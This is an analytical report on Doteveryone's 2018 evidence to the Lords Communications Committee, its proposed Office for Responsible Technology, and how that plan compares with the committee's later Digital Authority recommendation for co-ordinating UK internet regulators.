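# Doteveryone's evidence to the Lords Communications Committee and the Digital Authority proposal

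## What was the Lords inquiry, and what did Doteveryone tell it?

Doteveryone was a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, meaning technology whose makers consider its effects on society and try to limit the harm. In spring 2018 it gave oral and written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, which was examining internet regulation. In its final report of the inquiry, *Regulating in a digital world* (March 2019), the committee recommended a new public body, the Digital Authority, to co-ordinate the country's regulators. By then Doteveryone had published its own plan, for an Office for Responsible Technology.

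### The committee and its question

A Lords select committee is a small group of peers that investigates an area of policy. It invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and publishes recommendations. It cannot change the law or require ministers to act, though the government has committed to replying to select committee reports in writing. The House appoints the Select Committee on Communications each session to look at communications and broadcasting policy. The committee had thirteen members during this inquiry and was chaired by Lord Gilbert of Panteg.

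The committee issued its call for evidence on 29 March 2018, with a deadline of 11 May. It asked nine questions for the inquiry, which was titled "The internet: to regulate or not to regulate?" The first was whether specific regulation of the internet was needed, desirable or possible. Others covered platforms' legal liability for the content they host, the fairness of their moderation, what they should tell users about personal data and algorithms, the dominance of a few companies, and Brexit. The larger issue was whether the UK needed a new regulatory framework or could rely on its general law. The committee received more than 100 written submissions.

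No regulator was responsible for the internet as a whole. The committee listed thirteen bodies with some online role, and only the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images, dealt exclusively with the internet. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covered telecoms companies and "TV-like" material such as catch-up services. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined mergers and anti-competitive conduct, including by online businesses, and the Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body, handled online adverts. No regulator was specifically responsible for what ordinary users posted on social media, and under the EU's e-Commerce Directive a platform was not liable for illegal posts until it knew of them.

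There were also gaps between the regulators' remits. *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, a Doteveryone consultation paper (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018), gave the example of adverts targeted with personal data. These concerned both the Advertising Standards Authority and the ICO, but according to the paper neither was looking at the issue directly.

In January 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) launched the Digital Charter, a rolling programme of work on norms and rules for the online world. Its principles were that the internet should be free, open and accessible; that people should understand the rules that apply to them online; that companies and others should respect personal data; that people, especially children, should be kept safe online; that the rights people have offline should also apply online; and that society should share the benefits of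 new technology fairly. The peers wanted their inquiry to inform this work. The committee supported the Charter's principles "so far as they go" but judged them insufficient.

Martha Lane Fox, a member of the Lords, founded Doteveryone after giving the Dimbleby Lecture in 2015, according to The Datasphere's directory entry *Doteveryone*. She chaired the organisation, a registered charity, and Rachel Coldicutt was its chief executive.

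### Coldicutt before the committee

Coldicutt appeared on 8 May 2018, at the inquiry's fourth evidence session. Beside her sat Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society, a body that Vint Cerf and other internet pioneers set up in 1992, and Julian Coles, a consultant who had looked after the BBC's editorial policy for online services. The transcript is the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' *The internet* (2018). (The committee's final report dates its oral evidence from July, which is wrong.)

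Lord Gilbert began by asking whether the internet needed more regulation, and of what kind. Coldicutt replied that Doteveryone was "pretty unambiguously in favour". She did not think self-regulation, in which companies write and apply their own rules, could solve the problem alone. She was also wary of leaving regulation entirely to government, partly because government's own approach to the internet probably needed regulating too. Later that month, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller argued more fully that the state should face the same scrutiny as industry, because public services were coming to rely on shared data and automated decisions. Coldicutt wanted an independent body that understood how technology works, was backed by public education, and gave people somewhere to turn, since she said nobody currently knew whom to ask.

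She then tried to widen the inquiry beyond social media, which she called "the tip of the iceberg", a phrase the committee later quoted in the opening chapter of its report. She said the wider harms included addiction, bias, discrimination and "democracy hacking". She thought there were probably three areas to regulate (big tech, emerging tech and public sector tech), each needing a slightly different approach. No peer asked how the approaches would differ, and she did not return to the point.

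Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall asked how far platforms should be legally responsible for what they host. Coldicutt again looked beyond social media posts, calling content "a bit of a distraction". She said pernicious and bullying posts were a symptom of business models and of services designed to make people share and return, and that any question of liability was about changing those models. Her answer left open whether a platform should be legally liable for a particular post, and she did not say what a regulator would do about a business model it disliked.

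Baroness Quin described playing a word game on her phone, pressing "yes" when it asked to share her contact list, and finding no way to go back or learn what she had agreed to. Coldicutt said this was a dark pattern, a design that leads people into choices they would not ordinarily make. She proposed writing best-practice standards against such patterns, auditing companies' compliance and refining the standards over time. She also proposed making certain designs mandatory for a number of "key journeys", the sequences of screens through which users reach a decision. She thought the standards would be relatively easy to produce. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller suggested a precedent in the Web Accessibility Initiative, which sets standards for making websites usable by disabled people, and thought compliance could be compulsory.

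Baroness Benjamin asked how to make all users digitally literate and aware of their responsibilities. Coldicutt did not want to leave this to individuals, who were busy and already had too much to take in. She proposed a public health approach and suggested Public Health England as a model. Its mission was to protect and improve the nation's health and reduce health inequalities. A digital equivalent would look after people's well-being and give them a place to turn. The comparison helps explain why she disliked giving users more duties, but it fits badly with her demand for independence. Public Health England was an executive agency of the health department, and it mostly advised and protected the public rather than regulating companies. She also mentioned the public's faith in Which?, a consumer group that is independent but has no regulatory powers over technology firms.

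She was also uneasy about automated moderation. She said an algorithm is only as good as the terms someone sets for it, and that if Facebook defined hate crime itself, nobody outside the company could see how the algorithm applied that definition. In her view, such definitions should be agreed outside the company. She cited a school of thought that every algorithm should have a named person responsible for its parameters, and agreed when Lord Gilbert described this as her suggestion.

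### Where the other witnesses differed

Komaitis distinguished the internet's infrastructure, which moves packets of data, from the applications that run on it. He said that voluntary technical standards supported the infrastructure and that governments had no reason to regulate it. The behaviour that worried people occurred in applications, where he said the task was to regulate without stifling innovation. He defended the liability exemptions because a new firm that had to answer for everything it hosted might never enter the market. But he accepted that a platform might cross a threshold once it began to curate or publish content.

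He also had figures that weakened the case for Coldicutt's doubts about self-regulation. Under the European Commission's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, platforms removed 28% of the material reported to them in the first review, in 2016, 59% in the second, and 70% in the third, at the start of 2018. That is real progress, but it is weak evidence that companies would do the same if left to themselves. The Commission was monitoring the results, and Coles told the same hearing that it had threatened to legislate if platforms did not look for illegal content.

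Coles shared some of Coldicutt's impatience. He had worked on official good-practice guides for years and had noticed that nobody checked whether companies used them. He was now helping to set up an "internet commission", independent of government, to which companies would report in a common format and partly in private. Assessors would compare the companies' performance and recommend more regulation where the evidence supported it. Coles wanted this review to come before any regulator, which Coldicutt thought was already justified.

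They disagreed most sharply about whether companies should explain their rankings to users. Coles cited an Ofcom finding that 19% of British adults believed Google had to some extent checked the accuracy of the results it returned. He wanted companies to let ordinary users find out, in one click, the principles by which a search engine or news feed ranks things, though he hesitated to make this a statutory duty. Coldicutt replied that the likelihood of anybody looking was "incredibly low". She argued that the exercise would be cosmetic and would protect the company without informing anyone who needed it, because everybody expects speed and ease.

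Doteveryone's own research supports her point about ordinary users, finding that 58% of people signed up to terms and conditions without reading them. But she did not answer Coles's second argument, that academics and policy experts could not get at these principles either, and that no sensible debate could take place without them. An explanation that few users open may still be useful to a researcher or a regulator. The ICO made a similar distinction in its evidence to the committee, between a non-technical explanation for users and a duty to explain in more depth to the regulator.

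Coldicutt and Komaitis disagreed about users policing themselves. Komaitis gave Wikipedia as a good example of a community that governs itself by clear rules. Coldicutt objected that self-moderating communities tend to favour people who already have authority offline, and that women and people of colour were under-represented on Wikipedia.

A vote in the House interrupted the session once. When the peers had to adjourn again, Komaitis was partway through an answer on data protection. Lord Gilbert closed the hearing and asked the witnesses to finish their answers in writing and to respond to one question he had not reached.

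### The survey behind her figures

Coldicutt relied throughout on what the public had told Doteveryone. She said that over 60% thought there should be a consumer body for the internet. Over 90% thought it important to know their data was secure, but only 40% said they understood how companies used it.

The figures came from a survey by the research firm BritainThinks, described in Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018). The firm questioned 2,038 people online between 4 and 6 December 2017, and then 500 people by telephone, all of whom used the internet at most once a week. It weighted the answers by gender, age and region to match the adult population. The telephone group answered only broad questions about attitudes, so the detailed findings on data collection describe internet users, not the whole public. Focus groups with 32 people took place in Watford and Leeds in July 2017.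 The BBC paid for the work.

| What Coldicutt told the committee | What Doteveryone published |
|---|---|
| Over 60% wanted a consumer body | 60% wanted an "independent body"; 66% wanted a role for government and 61% for companies |
| Over 90% thought it important to know their data is secure | 95% |
| 40% claimed to understand how their data is used | No such figure in either survey report |
| Just over half agree to terms and conditions without looking | 58% |

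The first row matters most. BritainThinks asked who, if anyone, should enforce rules so that service providers treat customers, staff and society fairly. The shares add up to well over 100%, so people could choose several answers, and the most common choice was government. This weakens the survey's support for a body outside government. Coldicutt did tell the peers that people saw a role for government but perhaps not the capability, and Ohrvik-Stott and Miller give the supporting figure of only 36% who agreed that government could currently address their problems with the internet. The missing 40% may be in the full data, which Doteveryone released for anyone to download.

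A random sample of this size would be accurate to within about two percentage points, so there is little doubt that most people liked the idea of more accountability. It is less clear what they would give up for it, because the question, as Doteveryone reported it, did not mention what a new body would cost, what powers it would hold or how it would affect free services. The organisation that commissioned the survey was also campaigning for regulation. The fieldwork took place shortly before the scandal over the use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Doteveryone later wrote that the conversation about technology "changed fundamentally" after the scandal. Support for regulation does seem to have lasted. *Stronger Society*, Doteveryone's account of its 2020 follow-up, reported that 58% thought the technology sector had too little regulation.

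Baroness Bonham-Carter of Yarnbury said Doteveryone's research had found 83% of people "extraordinarily ignorant" about how companies collect and use their information. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher, 2018), the second report on the survey, reports more narrowly that 83% were unaware that companies can collect information about them that other people have shared. This practice was among the least understood in the survey. About 70% knew that companies record what they buy. Coldicutt replied that people understood the collection of what they actively did online much better than the collection of passive data such as location.

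### The written evidence

Doteveryone's written submission has the reference IRN0028. The following account is based on the three passages that the committee took from it for the final report.

In paragraph 40, the committee cited Doteveryone's statement that people "feel disempowered in the face of technologies" and strongly want companies and government to be more accountable. It also cited a complaint that internet companies mark their own homework, and concluded that the inequality "suggests that independent oversight is required". The survey finding therefore contributed to the peers' reasoning, though a public wish for accountability does not show which institution should provide it.

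The argument in paragraph 66 is stronger because it does not depend on polling. Doteveryone said that platforms' own policing of online harms lacks "democratic legitimacy". The public, civil society and government have little opportunity to say what counts as a harm, or when the damage outweighs the right to freedom of expression. This objection would hold even if every company moderated diligently. It is also a reply to Komaitis's removal rates, which measure how much a platform takes down, not who decided what should be removed.

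In paragraph 201 the committee used Doteveryone's definition of the precautionary principle. The principle applies when there are reasonable grounds to think an activity is harmful but the scale of the risk is not yet proven, and it requires organisations to show that their practices are reasonably safe. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller define it in nearly the same words and add an example. The Environment Agency can issue "stop notices" that halt an activity until the operator shows it is safe, and a regulator could likewise suspend an algorithm until someone has tested it for bias.

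The peers used the definition for a different purpose, as part of their account of the duty of care, a proposal that online services should have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to users. Its proponents were Lorna Woods, a professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant working with the Carnegie UK Trust. The Doteveryone paper, to which Perrin contributed, puts the duty of care under content regulation and the precautionary principle under the wider social effects of technology. The committee then recommended a duty of care for services that host and curate content which the public can openly upload and see. Doteveryone's wording therefore supported a measure about online content, a subject Coldicutt had called a distraction.

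By the time she spoke on 8 May, Doteveryone had recommended independent regulation only briefly, at the front of its first survey report. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller's paper came out on 25 May, two weeks after the committee's deadline for written evidence, and the plan for the Office for Responsible Technology followed in October. The case the peers heard for an independent body did not include a list of its powers, a budget or any account of how it would deal with Ofcom and the ICO.

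## How would Doteveryone's Office for Responsible Technology have worked?

Doteveryone supplied most of the missing detail between May and November 2018. In the process it changed its mind about the kind of body it wanted.

### From one regulator to a body that supports them all

In their May green paper, which put forward ideas for consultation, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller argued for an independent internet regulator. They thought existing regulators acted too late, looked at the results of technology rather than its design, and focused on individual rights while neglecting effects on society. Their main case study was the CMA. Competition regulators had traditionally watched consumer prices, which reveal little when people get a service free in exchange for their data. A technology company may also lose money for years and then quickly become dominant, because each new user makes the service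 more valuable to the others. A regulator that waits for high profits will probably intervene too late.

The regulator Doteveryone proposed might itself audit algorithms for discrimination, write design standards, study new markets, compile an index of online harms and act as an ombudsman, investigating complaints. It would also advise other regulators.

Doteveryone published the final plan on 10 October as *Regulating for Responsible Technology: Capacity, Evidence and Redress* (Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt, 2018). In the launch post, *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*, Ohrvik-Stott described it as a significant departure from the premise of "a single command-and-control regulator for all of the internet". He wrote that Doteveryone "came to realise that idea couldn't work", because every regulator now dealt with digital technology in its own sector. Connected cars raise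 questions of data security, for example, and lenders use algorithms to set mortgage rates. A regulator for everything digital would have to master all these sectors or override the regulators that already knew them. Richard Pope, whose comment Doteveryone published, thought such a regulator "would end up being the regulator of everything".

The October proposal differed less from the green paper than the launch post suggests. The green paper already warned that accountability "cannot be achieved by a single regulator alone", and most of the roles it proposed reappeared in October. An earlier Doteveryone post, *How do you solve a problem like technology?*, had listed modernised regulators and accessible ombudsmen as parts of a wider system. The main change was that the new body would help other regulators supervise the design of technology instead of supervising it directly.

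Doteveryone based the plan on 48 interviews, an open consultation, workshops and desk research. Ohrvik-Stott estimated that the interviews took over 35 hours in total, a "back-of-the-envelope" figure based on an average of 45 minutes each. That total covers the whole programme, so it probably includes conversations held in April, before the green paper. The consultation asked eleven questions and closed on 11 July, after its deadline was extended from 22 June.

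This kind of research is good at finding problems that insiders recognise. Regulators can explain where their powers stop, and some told Doteveryone that they were nervous about asking for more. But Doteveryone spoke mostly to professionals with an interest in the subject, and 48 interviews cannot establish how common a problem is across some 90 regulators or show that a new body would solve it. The case against a single regulator depends less on the interviews, since anyone can check that digital technology has spread into most regulated sectors.

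### Regulatory capacity

Ohrvik-Stott explained the plan further in a series of posts called *The Office for Responsible Technology*, with one each on empowering regulators, informing policymakers and the public, and helping people seek redress.

In its work with regulators, the Office would begin by independently reviewing their powers, funding, governance and remits. It would publish recommendations to Parliament on what to change and whether any new body was needed. Doteveryone gave the example of Ofcom, whose chief executive, Sharon White, had pointed out a gap in the regulation of social media content that Ofcom could not fill without direction from Parliament. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, had found that regulators varied in their freedom and resources to report such shortcomings. An outside reviewer could raise them without appearing to want to expand its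 own remit.

Doteveryone thought it unreasonable to expect each of the UK's 90 regulators to employ its own experts at industry standard, so the Office would keep a shared pool of specialists in subjects that many regulators need, such as testing algorithms, cyber security and the design patterns that steer users' choices. It would also bring regulators together on technologies that cross sectors, as the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury were planning to do on cryptocurrency.

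Regulators would exchange staff on secondment with technology companies, universities and civil society. This is an inexpensive way to acquire current knowledge, but it carries an obvious risk when a company's managers spend time inside the body that regulates them. Doteveryone proposed no safeguard against that risk in the post.

Finally, the Office would lead horizon scanning and help regulators build their own foresight teams. The green paper described how this already worked at the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. The Authority's policy team and an independent expert panel identified clinical developments and considered their legal, ethical and commercial implications. Their findings, published each year, led to policy reviews and new codes of practice. The Office might, in Ohrvik-Stott's example, warn regulators about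 security threats that quantum computing could bring.

Azeem Azhar, an entrepreneur and technology writer, raised a difficulty with this at an event in Parliament, which Doteveryone reported in *Let's prove tech companies wrong on regulation* (2018). He said Uber's first business plan was to dominate the market for high-end black limousines in about seven American cities. If founders cannot predict how their companies will develop, a regulator is unlikely to do better. Azhar preferred rules with defined outcomes, which regulators could roll back if the rules failed. But he agreed that people in the industry had foreseen some problems many years earlier, including the dominance of large networks.

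### Evidence and public information

Interviewees repeatedly asked Doteveryone for better evidence about online harms. The Office would first review what academics and charities already knew, then fill the gaps by doing or commissioning research. It would also test remedies, such as attempts to "inoculate" people against misinformation. Doteveryone wanted the Office to have statutory powers to compel the owners of digital technologies to provide information for this work, with confidential handling where intellectual property was at stake. This may be the most valuable power in the plan, because companies hold much of the data researchers would need, and Coles had already complained about academics' lack of access.

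The Office would also consult the public about values, for example how people weigh free speech against freedom from abuse. Doteveryone had heard concerns that regulators' innovation schemes favoured technologies with economic potential over those with social benefits. It hoped that agreed principles would give regulators more licence to act on harms that do not fit a narrow definition of consumer welfare. One reader, Tom Saunders, went further and asked for a regular dialogue between the public and regulators on the detailed work of regulation. Doteveryone published the suggestion but did not take it up in the post.

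For individuals, the Office would issue warnings about immediate risks, such as large data breaches, and run longer campaigns on subjects such as how online services make their money. The launch post cited Doteveryone's survey, in which 92% of people wanted a single place to find out their rights online and only 28% felt they knew where to go for help. These figures show a demand for clear information, but not that a new public body has to provide it. A joint website run by the existing regulators might satisfy many of the same people. Doteveryone also recognised that information could only achieve so much, since by its figures the average person would need 250 hours a year to read all their online terms and conditions.

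### Redress

Handling complaints was the most ambitious part of the plan. Doteveryone cited research by Ofcom and the ICO estimating that 45% of UK adults had experienced some form of online harm. No public body could handle complaints on that scale, so companies would have to deal with most of them first.

The Office would set standards for how companies handled complaints. They would report on this twice a year, and the Office would spot-check individual cases, rate each company's process and require the company to display its rating prominently. The Office could penalise companies that seriously and consistently failed to provide redress. Ohrvik-Stott suggested warning notices and fines.

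People who were still dissatisfied after going through a company's own complaints process could seek help from an outside body, known as backstop mediation. Industry would pay for this, giving companies a reason to settle complaints earlier. Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt insisted that the Office "must have teeth", noting that businesses took part in only 6% of cases where participation was voluntary. They gave the example of a borrower who pays more mortgage interest than the neighbours, suspects racial bias and cannot resolve the complaint with the broker. The Office could examine how the broker handled the complaint and commission an independent audit of the algorithm.

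The Office might not do this work itself, because Doteveryone wanted to adapt existing arrangements where possible. The financial ombudsman might take on mortgage algorithms, for example. New statutory ombudsmen could cover areas that had none, such as harmful but legal speech on social media. For companies based abroad, Ohrvik-Stott suggested international enforcement agreements or a legal representative in the UK, along with softer measures such as trust marks and public naming.

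The plan also included collective redress, in which people harmed in the same way can seek a remedy together. Any remedy given to one person would be open to others affected by the same problem. The green paper cited a precedent from the water regulator, Ofwat, which returned £7 million to customers after Thames Water misreported its data on sewer flooding. Parliament had recently rejected an amendment to the Data Protection Bill that would have allowed collective redress for breaches of data rights.

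### An example: online political advertising

Doteveryone named online political campaigning as a gap that the Office should review. It did not explain how all three functions would apply to this example, so the following account is an illustration.

The Electoral Commission enforced campaign spending rules, but its reports on digital advertising came months after the votes. The Office would first review the powers of the Commission and of related regulators such as the ICO. It might then recommend that Parliament require every online advert to name the group that paid for it. In the meantime, it could lend the Commission data specialists and warn it about new campaign techniques before the next election.

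The Office could use its information powers to obtain platforms' records of who had bought adverts and which groups of voters had seen them. It could publish an analysis and explain to voters how campaigns were targeting them. A voter who objected to an advert would complain to the platform. The Office would audit how the platform handled such complaints and might offer mediation.

The plan is strongest here on evidence and weakest on redress, because a settlement between a voter and a platform can't undo an advert's effect on an election. The review might not have added much either, because the gap was already known and closing it needed legislation. According to the green paper, the Commission had itself called for labels on digital adverts and more transparent spending after the 2017 election.

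### Cost and institutional form

Ohrvik-Stott estimated that the Office would cost about £37 million a year to run. He based the figure on "existing analogous bodies" but did not name them in the launch post or divide the sum between the three functions. It is also unclear whether the figure included the mediation that industry was to fund. The estimate is best treated as a rough guide, especially because the cost of mediation would depend on the number of unresolved complaints, which nobody knew. He added that the benefits would repay the money "a hundred times over", which would be £3.7 billion for each year of spending, but he gave no calculation to support this claim.

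Doteveryone proposed that the government "radically rethink and expand" the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the new advisory body on data and AI, to take on the Office's responsibilities. This would have used an institution that ministers had already committed to. But the CDEI sat inside DCMS and had no statutory powers, whereas the Office needed power to demand information and penalise companies. The green paper had also insisted that the new body sit outside government, both so that it could scrutinise the state and because governments rarely plan beyond the next election. Expanding the CDEI would therefore have required new legislation and a move out of the department, which is close to creating a new body.

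### Could it have closed the gaps?

The October plan placed the Office "above existing regulators" but gave it no power to command them. The Office would have had more direct power over technology companies than over the regulators it was meant to improve.

How much the Office would have needed the power to instruct regulators depends on why a problem has gone unaddressed. A shared pool of experts could help a regulator that lacks skill, even if the Office couldn't give it orders. An instruction would be useless to a regulator that lacks legal powers, as Ofcom did over social media, because only Parliament can grant them. The missing power matters when regulators could act but each leaves the problem to another, as Doteveryone believed had happened with targeted advertising. The Office could embarrass them in a published review, and that might be enough, but a regulator with other priorities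 could ignore it. The committee later proposed that its Digital Authority should be able to instruct regulators.

A reasonable argument for Doteveryone's more modest approach is that regulators answer for their own decisions and are harder to hold to account if another body sets their priorities. Lord Gilbert, who attended the event in Parliament, wanted regulators to coordinate their work, but warned that regulation based on broad principles could give them too much power without accountability to Parliament. Other guests differed on whether a new body was necessary. Damian Collins, who chaired the Commons committee on digital policy, was open to giving the work to Ofcom and the ICO. Dido Harding, a former chief executive of TalkTalk and a Doteveryone trustee, argued for a body concerned only with technology, as well as change at every regulator.

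### Should one body advise regulators and settle disputes?

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published the most detailed criticism, in a wiki entry on the October report. It thought the advisory role had "a great deal of merit" but saw no need to combine it with handling complaints. In its view, the laws of each sector usually matter more to a complaint than the technology involved. For instance, whether a lender has treated a borrower unlawfully depends mainly on financial and equality law, even if an algorithm made the decision.

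Doteveryone argued for combining them because complaints are an early source of evidence, so the Office could spot a sudden rise and alert the relevant regulator. Its own precedent weakens this argument. Ohrvik-Stott pointed to the energy sector, where three separate organisations, the regulator Ofgem, Citizens Advice and Ombudsman Services, shared what they learned under an agreement. Combining them would also create a conflict of interest, since the Office was to review the complaints body's performance and might be running it.

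Open Rights Group also doubted that mediation suited many online disputes. It discussed an example from the report, in which the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis sued Facebook over fake adverts that used his image. The advertiser also has an interest in that dispute, but Lewis and Facebook could settle without hearing from the advertiser. Few people would mind in this case, but the same procedure would apply when one user complained about another's lawful post. The platform would have good reason to side with the complainant and remove the post, because a complaint could make the platform liable if the post proved illegal.

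Open Rights Group's more serious objection was that a state body enforcing platforms' terms and conditions would be restricting speech that the law allows. Governments could then press companies to tighten their terms and leave the Office to enforce them. The group suggested considering independent self-regulation for social media instead, though that would revive Doteveryone's complaint about companies judging their own conduct.

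Doteveryone was willing to devolve complaints to ombudsmen, which would ease the conflict of interest and bring in specialist knowledge. But a statutory ombudsman for harmful but legal speech would face the same objection about free expression. The October report conceded that the number of social media cases would require "imaginative approaches" to mediation. In November Ohrvik-Stott acknowledged that many of his ideas on redress were "unproven in the UK". Doteveryone planned to develop them with Which?, Citizens Advice and the complaints service Resolver, and to hand the work over once the Office existed.

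## What was the Digital Authority, and how closely did it match Doteveryone's plan?

Five months after Doteveryone published its plan, the Lords Communications Committee recommended a Digital Authority that would do much of the same work. It would have more power over regulators than Doteveryone had proposed, but no role in settling complaints.

### Why the committee wanted a new body

The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications argued for the Digital Authority in chapter 6 of *Regulating in a digital world*, published on 9 March 2019. The inquiry began by asking how to improve internet regulation, but the peers came to think it was more important to ask how regulation should respond to the "digital world", their term for the environment of services that run over the internet. They saw four difficulties: online services cross borders, they change quickly, policymakers often do not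 understand the risks of new technology, and more than a dozen regulators each deal with part of the problem.

Caroline Normand, director of policy at Which?, told the committee that there were "underlaps" as well as overlaps between regulators. Kevin Bakhurst of Ofcom described one overlap in his evidence in October 2018, saying that Ofcom and the CMA both had powers over competition.

The peers worried about hasty action as well as delay. Jamie Bartlett, of the think tank Demos, warned that Parliament could easily pass bad laws aimed at how the internet works now. He thought news organisations frustrated at losing advertising to technology companies were feeding the public alarm behind such laws. Paul Bernal, a legal academic, pointed to inappropriate prosecutions and ineffective legislation, and wanted policymakers to understand the technology and the existing law before adding to it.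 But the committee thought competition law tends to take effect after the damage is done, often too late for a remedy. A permanent body that studied technology could help with both problems, though it would still have to decide how much evidence it needed before acting.

The committee recommended wider powers for the ICO, the CMA and Ofcom, with the Digital Authority to co-ordinate them. It did not propose a single internet regulator, but left open whether the country might need one later. Doteveryone had come to a similar view between May and October 2018.

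### The ten functions

The committee listed ten functions for the Digital Authority, most of which have a counterpart in Doteveryone's plan. The list is missing from the web version of chapter 6 but appears in the PDF.

| Digital Authority function | Nearest equivalent in Doteveryone's plan |
|---|---|
| Continually assess regulation and recommend new powers to fill gaps | Independent reviews of regulators' powers, funding, governance and remits, with recommendations to Parliament |
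| Set up a centre of expertise on digital trends, to scan for new risks and gaps | Horizon scanning, and help for regulators' own foresight teams |
| Help regulators apply the law effectively, in the public interest and in line with the committee's ten principles | Support for regulators, guided by values that emerge from public consultation |
| Inform Parliament, government and public bodies about new technology | Research and evidence reviews on the benefits and harms of technology |
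| Provide expert investigators for regulators to consult on specific investigations | A shared pool of technical specialists |
| Survey public attitudes, and ensure that regulators and policymakers take account of people's concerns | Continuing public consultation about values |
| Raise public awareness of digital issues | Warnings about immediate risks, and longer campaigns |
| Engage with the technology sector | Consultation with companies, and exchanges of staff |
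| Ensure respect for human rights and children's rights online | No separate function |
| Liaise with European and international bodies | No separate function, but a suggestion of international enforcement agreements |

The two proposals overlap most in their work with regulators, and the committee had heard good evidence that regulators needed the help. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said that the ICO's budget had risen by 58% in a year and that the government had let her pay specialists more. She still faced a skills shortage, and at one point the ICO had lost a quarter of its expert staff to better-paying employers. Bakhurst said there was a good supply of people with the right skills but an even bigger demand for them. If two of the best-known regulators struggled to recruit, smaller ones would probably do worse, so sharing investigators makes sense. But the Digital Authority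 would hire from the same small group and might take staff from the regulators it was supposed to help.

The two plans differ more on evidence. The committee said the Digital Authority should have enough money to carry out research, but chapter 6 does not mention giving it the power to demand information from companies, which Doteveryone wanted for the Office. Without that power, the Digital Authority would have to rely on published data, what companies chose to provide, or regulators that could demand information under their own laws. That might work for personal data, which the ICO already regulates, but it would be less useful for studying how a platform's design affects its users.

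Their approaches to values also differ. The committee had already settled on ten principles to guide all regulation of the digital world:

- parity, meaning equivalent outcomes online and offline
- accountability
- transparency
- openness to innovation and competition
- privacy
- ethical design
- protection for children online
- equality and respect for people's human rights
- better public understanding of the digital world
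- democratic accountability, proportionality and an evidence-based approach.

The peers drew their principles from the evidence they received, whereas Doteveryone had left it to the Office to develop principles through consultation. Regulators could start using the committee's list at once. But a list does not resolve conflicts between principles, for instance when protecting children means checking every user's age and so reducing their privacy. The Digital Authority's surveys might show what people preferred in such a case, but its functions did not include revising the principles.

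It is also unclear how binding the principles would have been. The committee said Parliament can write principles into law and require companies to comply with them, or use them more loosely to guide rule-making. Denham gave data security as an example of a legal principle. The law requires "appropriate" safeguards rather than a specific encryption standard, which would soon be out of date, and companies regularly complain that they do not know what is appropriate. In its conclusions the committee described its ten principles as a guide to developing and implementing regulation, but in the summary it called them "agreed and enforceable". A company could not breach "ethical design" until a law or a regulator had defined it.

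### The power to instruct regulators

The largest difference between the plans was that the committee wanted the Digital Authority to be able to "instruct regulators to address specific problems or areas", while Doteveryone's Office could only have reviewed regulators and made recommendations. If a problem fell outside every regulator's remit, the Digital Authority would instead advise the government and Parliament that new or stronger legal powers were needed.

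An example of how this might have worked is targeted advertising, which Doteveryone had identified as a gap between the ICO and the Advertising Standards Authority. The Digital Authority could have instructed the ICO to investigate how advertisers used personal data, and lent it investigators. It is less clear what the authority could have required of the Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body. In its summary, the committee said only that the Digital Authority would "bring together" non-statutory organisations.

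An instruction would help most where regulators had the necessary powers and failed to use them, but the committee did not show that this happened often. Its main evidence in chapter 6 was a remark by Matt Reynolds, a journalist at *Wired UK*, that existing bodies had consistently failed to step up or to see that their remit extended online. Denham and Ofcom's witnesses described a good deal of co-operation. The ICO had a Financial Conduct Authority employee on secondment, Ofcom had worked with the ICO on nuisance calls, and Ofcom and the CMA had an agreement that helped them decide who should lead on certain cases. Denham thought much of this work was "probably not well known". These witnesses had an interest in showing that the system worked, but they gave specific examples, and the committee did not explain where such arrangements had failed.

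The Digital Authority's board would have consisted of the relevant regulators' chief executives and independent non-executive members, one of whom would be the chair. The advantage is that the people who agreed a decision would also be in charge of carrying it out. A board like this would be practical for a dozen or so regulators, but hardly for all 90 that Doteveryone wanted to support. But the board would be giving instructions to its own members, and a chief executive might hesitate to press for an instruction that another regulator did not want, knowing that the next one could be for their own organisation. Much would depend on the number of independent members and how the board voted, but the committee did not specify either, or say what would happen if a regulator refused an instruction.

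The committee wanted the Digital Authority to be politically impartial and independent of government, but also to co-ordinate from "the heart of the Government" and report to a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and co-ordinates policy across government. The choice is understandable, because digital technology concerns many departments and a body under DCMS might struggle to influence the others. But a minister could press the Digital Authority to direct Ofcom on a sensitive question about online speech, a risk that Doteveryone's Office would not have posed because it would have had no power to give instructions. Bakhurst had told the peers that independence helped give a regulator credibility.

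To balance this, the committee proposed a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament on digital matters. The Digital Authority would report to Parliament every quarter and regularly give evidence to the joint committee on whether regulators had adequate powers and resources. Doteveryone had not proposed a dedicated committee to receive the Office's recommendations. These arrangements fit Lord Gilbert's concern about accountability to Parliament, which he had raised at Doteveryone's event in November 2018.

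The committee said the Digital Authority must be "properly funded" but did not estimate its cost, whereas Doteveryone had given a rough estimate for the Office.

### Complaints and appeals

Helping people seek redress was one of the Office's three main purposes, but it is not among the Digital Authority's ten functions. The committee dealt with complaints elsewhere in its report, recommending that Ofcom have the power to investigate whether platforms upheld their community standards, consider appeals against moderation decisions, and fine companies that persistently breached their own terms of use.

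The committee's proposals covered part of what Doteveryone wanted. A person whose post a platform had wrongly removed could appeal to Ofcom, but the mortgage borrower in Doteveryone's example, who suspects racial bias, could not. The committee also suggested giving people a right to ask how an algorithm had profiled them, and letting the ICO audit algorithms where the risks were greatest. Those measures could produce evidence of discrimination, but nobody would mediate between the borrower and the broker.

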